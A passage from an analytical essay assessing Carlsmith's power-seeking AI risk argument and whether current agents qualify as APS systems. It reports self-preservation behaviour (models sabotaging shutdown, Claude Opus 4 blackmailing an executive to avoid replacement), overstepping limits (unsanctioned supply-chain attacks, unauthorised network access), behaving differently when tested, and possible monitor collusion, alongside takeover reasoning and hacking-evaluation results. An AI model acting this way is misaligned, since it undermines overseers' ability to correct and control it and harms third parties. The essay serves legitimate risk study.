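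0.40 × 0.65 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.29

The extra 25 percentage points represent futures that contain only weaker systems. If those systems never disempower humanity, a 40% chance in the original futures and a zero chance in the added ones average 29%. If the weaker systems have a 20% chance instead, the average is about 34% and the total is 6.1%, so the looser definition includes a real risk that the stricter one leaves out. Both calculations assume that the second, third and fourth premises are as likely in the added futures as in the original ones.

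This means people can't safely combine Carlsmith's later credences with someone else's forecast for AGI. His 40% for the fifth premise applies to systems that meet his threshold, given that the first four premises are true.

### Incentives to build APS systems

Carlsmith gave the second premise a 20% chance of being false in 2021, though it might seem obvious now that companies sell AI agents. He used "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, companies might build systems that plan and are strategically aware without wanting either property for its own sake. He had three reasons to expect this.

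He gave the most weight to usefulness. Planning helps with new, complicated tasks that leave little room for trial and error, such as launching a product or designing an experiment. It may even help a system that only answers questions, because it must decide what information to gather and which line of reasoning to follow. Strategic awareness is useful for similar reasons. A system can't do much for a business or a political campaign without understanding how people and institutions respond.

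The available techniques could also push developers towards APS systems. There may be too little data to train a separate program for most useful tasks, so developers might do better to train one planner with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each task. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation.

Finally, planning and awareness might appear as unintended byproducts. A network trained only to predict text could develop internal planning because planning improves its predictions, and its designers might not notice. A system could also infer strategically important facts from information that looked harmless. Or several modules could interact in ways nobody expected.

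Carlsmith also listed reasons to doubt that developers would need or want APS systems. Translation and protein classification don't seem to require one, and other tasks might not either. Specialised systems may need less planning and awareness, just as a factory worker doesn't need to understand the whole company. Some developers might avoid these properties because they are risky, or because a system that had them might deserve moral concern. He wrote that it would be a substantial comfort to learn that APS systems had no special advantage.

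*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that agents are useful, but leaves open whether every sufficiently capable system must be an agent. Language models are not very agentic on their own, but developers can place them inside larger systems that turn a user's request into a plan, carry it out and revise it in response to feedback. These systems could be very valuable because they can replace human labour. People may therefore choose to build agents even if a system can be highly capable without being one.

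The commercial case is weaker for the most worrying kind of agent, one that cares about the unlimited future. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith says he knows of no strong argument that companies would profit from such AI. Many tasks take only hours or days, which leaves a system little time to acquire power and use it. Longer tasks, such as managing someone's pension or helping a company grow for five years, give a system more reason to be patient.

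### Why an AI might want power

The third and fourth premises rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same means. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the power-seeking argument as one of two influential arguments that AI could be catastrophic.

Carlsmith's version concerns APS systems that sometimes misbehave by making strategically aware plans for problematic objectives. He expects such a system, by default, to seek power in unintended ways in at least some circumstances. Power gives an agent more options, which makes it more likely to achieve its objectives. Following Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, he lists five things that would help with many objectives: staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better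 technology and acquiring resources.

He gives a small experimental example. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world containing movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers started using ramps to get over the barricades, the hiders learned to take the ramps first and lock them away.

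The experiment shows that training can produce resource-seeking without directly rewarding it. But it provides little evidence about whether developers could train the behaviour away, since nobody was trying to discourage it. It is also unclear how much the players were planning.

Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. The grid system might plan carefully to send all the electricity to town A but never consider a plan that involved gaining power, because training had discouraged such plans. He thinks this would be wonderful news for safety but suspects it would be hard to achieve, because the system would have to keep overlooking an effective method that it knew enough to recognise.

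A common objection, similar to Garfinkel's couch potato example, is that most people understand the uses of power but don't spend their lives pursuing it. Carlsmith again replies that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to build a billion-dollar company, because it takes enormous effort and is unlikely to succeed.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad thinks arguments of this kind run together three claims of increasing strength:

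- *Goal Realization:* certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim is easy to accept, but it doesn't imply the second. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim needs even more support. Most people want to be paid, very few rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad adds that fear of failure isn't the only reason, since most people don't find world domination appealing.

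The power-seeking argument requires more than misalignment. An AI that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to overthrow anyone. For the argument to work, a system must give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it would accept disempowering people.

Thorstad doubts that training mistakes will be this severe. He discusses an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused because its aim would be to reduce suffering and save lives. He notes that GPT-4o was far from the best model available.

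This is good evidence that a modern system wouldn't make the mistake Russell describes by misunderstanding the request. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the power, because a system can understand an objective without pursuing it. Carlsmith argued in 2021 that capable systems would probably understand the right objectives, and that the main difficulty is getting them to pursue those objectives.

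Thorstad's third claim may also be stronger than Carlsmith needs. The fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and the fifth concerns their combined effect. A few companies releasing badly misaligned systems would be enough, even if most intelligent agents would never behave that way. But with this defence, Carlsmith can no longer infer that systems will seek power just because power is useful. He needs evidence about which systems developers will build and what those systems will care about.

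### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers several of these results, and his 2026 paper concentrates on one by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, such as rooms, and each state has a reward. They define the power of a state as follows:

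Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state the agent is in.
- γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones.
- V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would get by following the best possible plan from s, with later rewards counting for less.
- R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts it because power concerns what the agent can achieve next.
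- E means the average over all the rewards the states might have, weighted by their probabilities.
- (1 − γ) ÷ γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers copies of all the options another state has, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most rearrangements of the rewards. They also show that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. An agent that has been switched off has no options, so staying on is better under most rearrangements.

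A simplified example shows where "most" comes from. Suppose an agent must choose one of four final states and stay in it forever, and in one of those states the agent is switched off. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and the agent prefers to stay on in the other 18.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as disempowering humanity. For example, an agent might want to keep its options open so that it could save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also gather resources at others' expense, but their theorems don't establish this.

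He also thinks the threat might have an absurdly simple solution. Designers could replace the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. In the simplified example, nine such states would make 9 of the 12 final states harmless, and the highest reward would fall on one of them in 75% of arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would now end up in Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues accept this, designers have an easy way to make agents safe. They could reply that a clever agent would see all nine states as much the same, but then they could no longer predict its behaviour by counting states.

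Thorstad's most important objection is that training doesn't assign values at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can imagine a version of him with those two values swapped, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more possible rankings in which he does something terrible, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

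The 2024 paper adds that many theorems ignore what designers will do and use simple models of learning for agents supposedly clever enough to defeat humanity. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few aims are likely to be widely shared: keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance.

Carlsmith agrees about the danger of counting. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he repeats a point he heard from Garfinkel, that most ways of arranging car parts don't produce a working car, but this is no reason to expect a car from a factory to break down. The theorems explain why power is useful to so many possible agents, but how often real training produces agents that pursue it is an empirical question.

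### Carlsmith's later framework

A commenter on the 2024 essay accused Carlsmith's 2021 report of ignoring what an AI stands to gain or lose. Carlsmith pointed out that the report had discussed ways to limit an AI's options and incentives. But he also called the report's treatment of instrumental convergence one of its weakest parts, and credited Thorstad, Gallow, Garfinkel and others with raising similar concerns.

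He pointed out that the 2021 thesis moves from misbehaviour in some possible circumstances to power-seeking in some possible circumstances, but a catastrophe requires power-seeking in circumstances that actually occur. Someone might be willing to steal a billion dollars if they found it unguarded, but never get the chance. To predict what an AI will do, one has to consider its objectives, abilities and situation together.

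Carlsmith's later framework compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. His 2025 essay illustrates this with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has to consider how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she objects to lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and how bad it would be to get caught.

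Some invented numbers illustrate how these considerations interact. Suppose keeping her job is worth 50 to her, and having the money while living on the run is worth 90. Her dislike of lying and stealing takes off 15, so a successful theft is worth 75. Failure is worth −60.

| Chance of success | Expected value of stealing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | Keep the job |
| 81% | 49.4 | Keep the job, narrowly |
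| 99% | 73.7 | Steal |

If her conscience took off 45 instead of 15, even certain success would be worth only 45, and she would keep her job whatever the odds. Theft therefore becomes less attractive if her job, her scruples or the company's security improves. Carlsmith thinks people should use a similar mix of methods with AI, instead of relying entirely on perfect motives or perfect security.

The framework also shows how much the classic argument depends on the AI being able to take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to worry about failure and could probably find a method that didn't violate any scruples it had, so even a slight preference for having power might be enough to motivate a takeover. In Bostrom's example, an AI takes over the world to make sure it has made one paperclip. Carlsmith notes that this plan would look less appealing if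 the attempt carried even a 1% risk that someone would destroy the paperclip.

The APS category has a low capability threshold, but the argument for expecting power-seeking is clearest for systems far above it. For systems that could take over only with difficulty, Carlsmith now says there is no very clean argument, only a list of problems that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

How easily an AI could take over depends partly on what other AI exists at the time. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith argues that by the time the first superintelligent agent arrives, somewhat weaker systems will already be improving computer security and monitoring their successors. He is fairly hopeful that this could stop any single AI from taking over easily. But humanity would then depend on the weaker systems, which might cooperate with the AI they were supposed to monitor.

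## Do current AI agents meet the three APS conditions?

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. There is now much more evidence that some systems have both, along with advanced capability, but it comes from separate experiments on different systems. For example, one model broke into a simulated company network, while researchers found signs of planning inside another. A single system has to meet all three conditions to count as an APS system, so combining these results doesn't show that any one system qualifies.

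### Hacking

Hacking has some of the strongest test results of the tasks Carlsmith lists as sources of power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

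AISI then worked with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had none, and it followed many recommended defensive practices. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

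| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show what a customer could do with the public versions, or how the models would fare against a security team that was watching.

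Carlsmith also requires a system to do nearly all of the work itself, and the models did so here. People chose the target and started each run. The models then formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

It is harder to say whether current AI agents outperform the best humans. An elite team may be able to break into a well-protected network just as quickly as an agent that has done so. A direct comparison would give both the same network, tools and starting access. Smaller tasks offer some hints. According to Digital Today, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a compiled program functioned, a job that AISI thought could take a human expert about 12 hours.

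Tests on real products show a clearer limit. The security company Irregular tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39% of Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any Elite challenges. If the best human hackers can solve some Elite challenges, they are still ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the most difficult targets.

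But an attacker can gain a lot of power without breaking into the most difficult targets. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost $16,800, and many copies of the model could run at once. No human team can attack a hundred companies at that price. Whether the model outperforms the best humans therefore depends on whether speed, cost and scale count. They probably should, because Carlsmith chose his tasks for the power they bring, and an attacker gains power from the number of attacks as well as from skill.

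A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. That is good evidence of dangerous ability, but the threshold isn't based on a comparison with people, so a system could meet it and still be worse than the best human hackers.

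### Mathematics

Mathematics offers a better comparison with the best humans, because they have already tried and failed to solve the same problems. For example, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, after it had been open since 1859. Since a mathematician and a model share the credit, the proof doesn't by itself show what the model could have done alone.

An AI system worked more independently on a proof from the same month. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *The Quantum Insider* reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found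 the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean, a program that checks proofs, has certified the proof and that experts have gone through it and understood it.

On at least one famous problem, an AI system has succeeded where the best humans had failed. But research involves deciding which questions are worth asking as well as proving stated conjectures, and the evaluation organisation METR has found that models are much weaker at this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

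AI agents have most clearly outperformed human experts in mathematics, but proving a famous conjecture brings very little power over anyone. Hacking is closer to what Carlsmith's capability condition is about.

### What METR's time horizons measure

A long task usually requires planning, at least when a person does it, so one source of evidence about planning is how long a task an AI agent can complete. METR measures this with *time horizons*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

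1. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

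A 27-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The estimate also assumes a person who is new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time. The agent may not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

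The horizon also shrinks quickly if we demand more reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have these horizons:

| Required success rate | Odds of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 hours |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | About 16 minutes |

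METR reports 50% and 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Even the 50% figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon between about 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time was more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation.

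Equal multiples of the time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Horizons in ordinary work appear to be far shorter. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the 50% horizon for that work is a few hours at most. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at an 80% success rate. Extending METR's trend with general benchmark scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, but the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data was about 12 minutes, which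 is 133 times shorter. The gap fell to 33 times when similar models were compared. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make its agents look less capable than they are, an objection Naam discusses.

Success at long tasks is still useful evidence that an agent plans, though it isn't proof. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only if one remembers what has already been tried. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced time horizons, attributes much of the growth in them to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An agent that plans would show both of these traits.

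### Looking for plans inside a network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked directly for planning by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. A language model produces text a piece at a time, so it could choose a rhyme before writing the line or look for one only when it reaches the end.

Researchers broke the network's activity down into patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. After a first line that ended in "grab it", patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. It ended that line with "rabbit".

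This could have been a coincidence, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for an unrelated word, it wrote a line that led up to that word. This showed that the pattern helped determine what the model wrote. The model represented a possible result and chose the steps that would lead there, which is, in a very small way, what Carlsmith means by planning.

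A similar experiment is relevant to Garfinkel's disagreement with Kokotajlo about whether a game-playing network can plan without a separate search procedure. Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), studied the network of the chess program Leela with the program's search turned off. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity, with 92% accuracy in positions chosen for the test. Disturbing the activity linked to that future move also made the network worse at choosing its current move.

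The result supports Kokotajlo's suggestion that a large enough network could learn to look ahead by itself, but such a network would still have the limit Garfinkel pointed out, a fixed number of layers.

### A model in an agent loop

An agent loop relaxes that limit. Software around the model gives it a goal and some tools, carries out each action the model chooses, and returns the result as new text. The model can write down a plan, try the first step, read any error message and revise the plan. Each pass through the network is short, but the written record lets each pass build on earlier ones, so the system can reason for thousands of steps.

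Like Carlsmith's automated CEO, the system can therefore be a planner even if the model alone isn't, as long as the plan affects its actions. This could be tested by changing an agent's written plan halfway through a task. If the agent follows the altered version, the plan was guiding it. If it continues as before, the written plan wasn't guiding it, though it may have been planning somewhere else.

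Calling a product an "agent" doesn't establish that it meets the three APS conditions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A thermostat comes close to meeting that definition. They also describe an older distinction between reactive systems, which follow fixed rules for each situation, and deliberative systems, which reason using an internal model of their surroundings.

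The behaviour that AISI saw on Zero Energy looks deliberative. There was no planted route, so the models had to guess where a weakness might be, test the guess and use the result to decide what to try next. Fixed reactions could hardly have succeeded in all 12 runs. Of the three APS conditions, current agents most clearly meet the planning condition. The case is weaker for a bare model that answers a single question, though the rhyming experiment suggests that it does some planning too.

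### What agents know about their situation

Strategic awareness is harder to establish because a system must both know the effects of having power and use that knowledge when it plans. Experiments often test only whether it has the knowledge.

Modern language models can easily explain what more computing power would let them do or what would happen if someone switched them off. They can also find out where they are running. In April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can reach and learn. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

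Models can also often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of 1,000 interactions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Because the models were asked directly, the experiment doesn't show whether they consider that they might be being tested when nobody raises the subject.

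An agent can understand power well in general and still be wrong about whether it is exercising any. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. If Claude believed what it was told, it misjudged what its actions would do. The people running the tests had misjudged this too.

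### Using that knowledge in plans

Shutdown experiments come closer to testing what an agent does with its knowledge. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave agents a series of simple problems and told them the computer might shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the task, up to 97% of the time in certain conditions. A few did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

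Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The agents had two conflicting instructions and may have prioritized finishing the problems. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied.

This is a good reason to doubt that the agents cared about staying on for its own sake. But strategic awareness concerns knowledge rather than motives. On either explanation, the agents recognised that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and they acted on that. They could therefore answer Carlsmith's question about being turned off and use the answer, at least in a simple case where the instructions drew attention to it.

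Another experiment links an agent's choices to whether it believes it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company that planned to replace it. The model could try to prevent this by blackmailing an executive, and did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. Its belief probably influenced its choice, but the runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and the model might have described the situation differently because it was already inclined to act differently.

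More recent evidence concerns access to computers, which is useful for many tasks. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks compromise software or suppliers that the real target relies on. AISI had already disclosed an incident during routine testing in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack. An agent that attacks a supplier to reach someone else uses one kind of access to get another, which is close to what Carlsmith means by planning with an understanding of power.

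However, these cases only show agents using knowledge about a few kinds of power over short periods. It is reasonable to infer that an agent would use what it knows about money, politics or public opinion in the same way, since the same network contains all of this knowledge and can act on some of it.

### The case for and against calling them APS systems

The best candidate for an APS system is GPT-6.2 Astra in an agent loop with its safeguards off. It broke into a hardened network at low cost and without help, adapting its approach as it went, and its model of the world almost certainly includes what control of a company's computers would make possible. Carlsmith's definition requires advanced capability only on "some set of tasks", allows plans of any length, and requires reasonable rather than perfect accuracy about power. On this reading, GPT-6.2 Astra probably meets the definition already.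 The weakest step in this argument is the comparison with the best human hackers.

The classification doesn't depend on whether these systems have goals of their own or only pursue what a user asks for and stop when the task ends. Carlsmith deliberately included systems that plan only when someone gives them a task. The difference does matter for predicting what the systems will do.

A more serious objection is that current agents can't stay coherent for long enough. A takeover, or even a long business campaign, would require an agent to follow a plan for months, remember what it had done and recover from mistakes. Horizons of about a day at 50% reliability are far short of that, and the figures from OpenAI's internal work are even shorter. The 2021 definition doesn't require such long plans. By Carlsmith's later standard, current agents are coherent enough for some tasks but not for many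 others.

The objection that current agents are unreliable is strongest against the capability condition. Results from freelance projects and Epoch AI's office tasks suggest that no system is close to the higher threshold Carlsmith considered, at which machines beat human workers at roughly any task. People who use that threshold can reasonably deny that APS systems exist yet, but it is stricter than the definition in his argument.

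The safeguards also affect the answer, because a product with safeguards is a different system from the model alone. If the safeguards reliably stop the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra from hacking, that version may not have advanced capability in hacking, even though it contains the same network. Anyone who can remove the safeguards or steal the network has a different system, which may have that capability.

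### Why an APS system may not be a catastrophic risk

Being an APS system is only the first premise of Carlsmith's argument. If someone became certain that such systems exist and kept his other 2021 credences, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 would rise from 5.1% to about 7.9%:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

If APS systems arrived decades before 2070, that might well be a reason to change the other credences too, but it wouldn't show that any existing system could disempower humanity.

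METR reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July 2026. The argument depends on several separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. None of these claims can be inferred from whether the models plan or understand power.

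Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the conclusion as METR's best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the private version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

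The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions during the process.

A system's capabilities can be both advanced and too limited to cause a catastrophe. For example, a system might outperform the best humans at one useful task but still be unable to take over a country, let alone keep control of it.

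METR drew a similar distinction about automated AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A judgement based on the limited capabilities of current systems needs regular updating. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would more than double in the four months from July to November. Evidence about what systems would do with greater abilities isn't improving as clearly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or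 only taught them to pass the tests.

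## Can AI be catastrophic without being an APS system?

AI that doesn't meet the three APS conditions could still contribute to a catastrophe, because people might do the planning themselves or come to depend on systems that fail. Carlsmith acknowledges that there are many other ways to worry about AI, some of them existential. He claims only that power-seeking is the most salient route to existential catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour.

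His reason is that a system that doesn't seek more power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it threatened humanity. This reply is convincing for most malfunctions, but it assumes that people notice in time and are willing and able to act.

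### Misuse of a scientific tool

Suppose a company builds a program that designs proteins for new medicines. Someone steals a copy, uses it to help design a dangerous pathogen, and manages to produce and release it. The program may have advanced capability in one branch of science, but it lacks agentic planning and strategic awareness because it pursues no objective and its model of the world covers only molecules. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that people could misuse even a deliberately non-agentic AI in this way, or use it to write propaganda that sways an election.

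Carlsmith's reply works for the program, which has almost no power of its own and can't resist being deleted, but not for the person, who has gained power from the program and has good reason to hide. Deleting the program also wouldn't stop the pathogen from spreading once it had been released.

Permanent harm would require a pathogen that killed everyone, or so many people that the survivors could never rebuild. This route doesn't refute Carlsmith, because his claim excludes misuse, where a person intends the harm. But it does mean that his estimate of the risk from power-seeking covers only part of the existential risk from AI.

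### Correlated failure of infrastructure

Backups protect infrastructure because independent parts rarely fail together, but copies of the same AI model aren't independent. Suppose ten regional electricity grids each rely on an AI controller, and a rare kind of storm has a 1% chance of making any one controller fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same storm is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten run the same model and share the same flaw, the chance could be close to 1%.

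The damage would then spread, because water pumps, fuel stations, telephones, payment systems and the crews who repair the grid all need electricity. The controllers might plan in the limited way that a route-finding program does, but they would lack strategic awareness.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a catastrophe that builds up from smaller harms. In this scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations gradually wear down a society's resilience, until a series of crises causes an irreversible collapse. Jedlička (2026) summarises and criticises the scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?*

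Jedlička objects that the feedback in this scenario only makes things worse. In practice, people also react to harm in ways that reduce it. After one regional blackout, regulators might require grids to use different models and keep manual controls. This is a good objection if small failures come first, but a flaw that only a rare storm exposes might give no warning.

Of the four routes, this one fits Carlsmith's reply best, because a blackout is impossible to miss and the controllers wouldn't resist repairs. The limit set by a system's existing power is less reassuring, because people can raise it. Bales and colleagues point out that humans might voluntarily give AI systems significant power because the systems are useful, as when a military lets AI control its drones. Even so, a long blackout could kill a great many people without permanently ending human control. To cause permanent harm,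 a blackout would probably have to destroy the knowledge and equipment needed for recovery, or set off something worse, such as a nuclear war.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which nothing needs to malfunction. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people can influence them directly, through voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because they depend on human work. For example, farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they earn money from it, and customers can pay for it because other people need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of economic output, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% for over a century.

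The process would begin with ordinary business decisions:

1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, never gets tired and is easy to copy. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose customers to those that don't.
2. People and employers stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacement more attractive.
3. Companies use their growing profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.
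4. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of wages, so they have less reason to listen to citizens.

People might become richer while losing influence over the economy. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while consumers' spending grows from 70 to 140. Consumers can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 14%, so they have much less say in what it produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford basic necessities.

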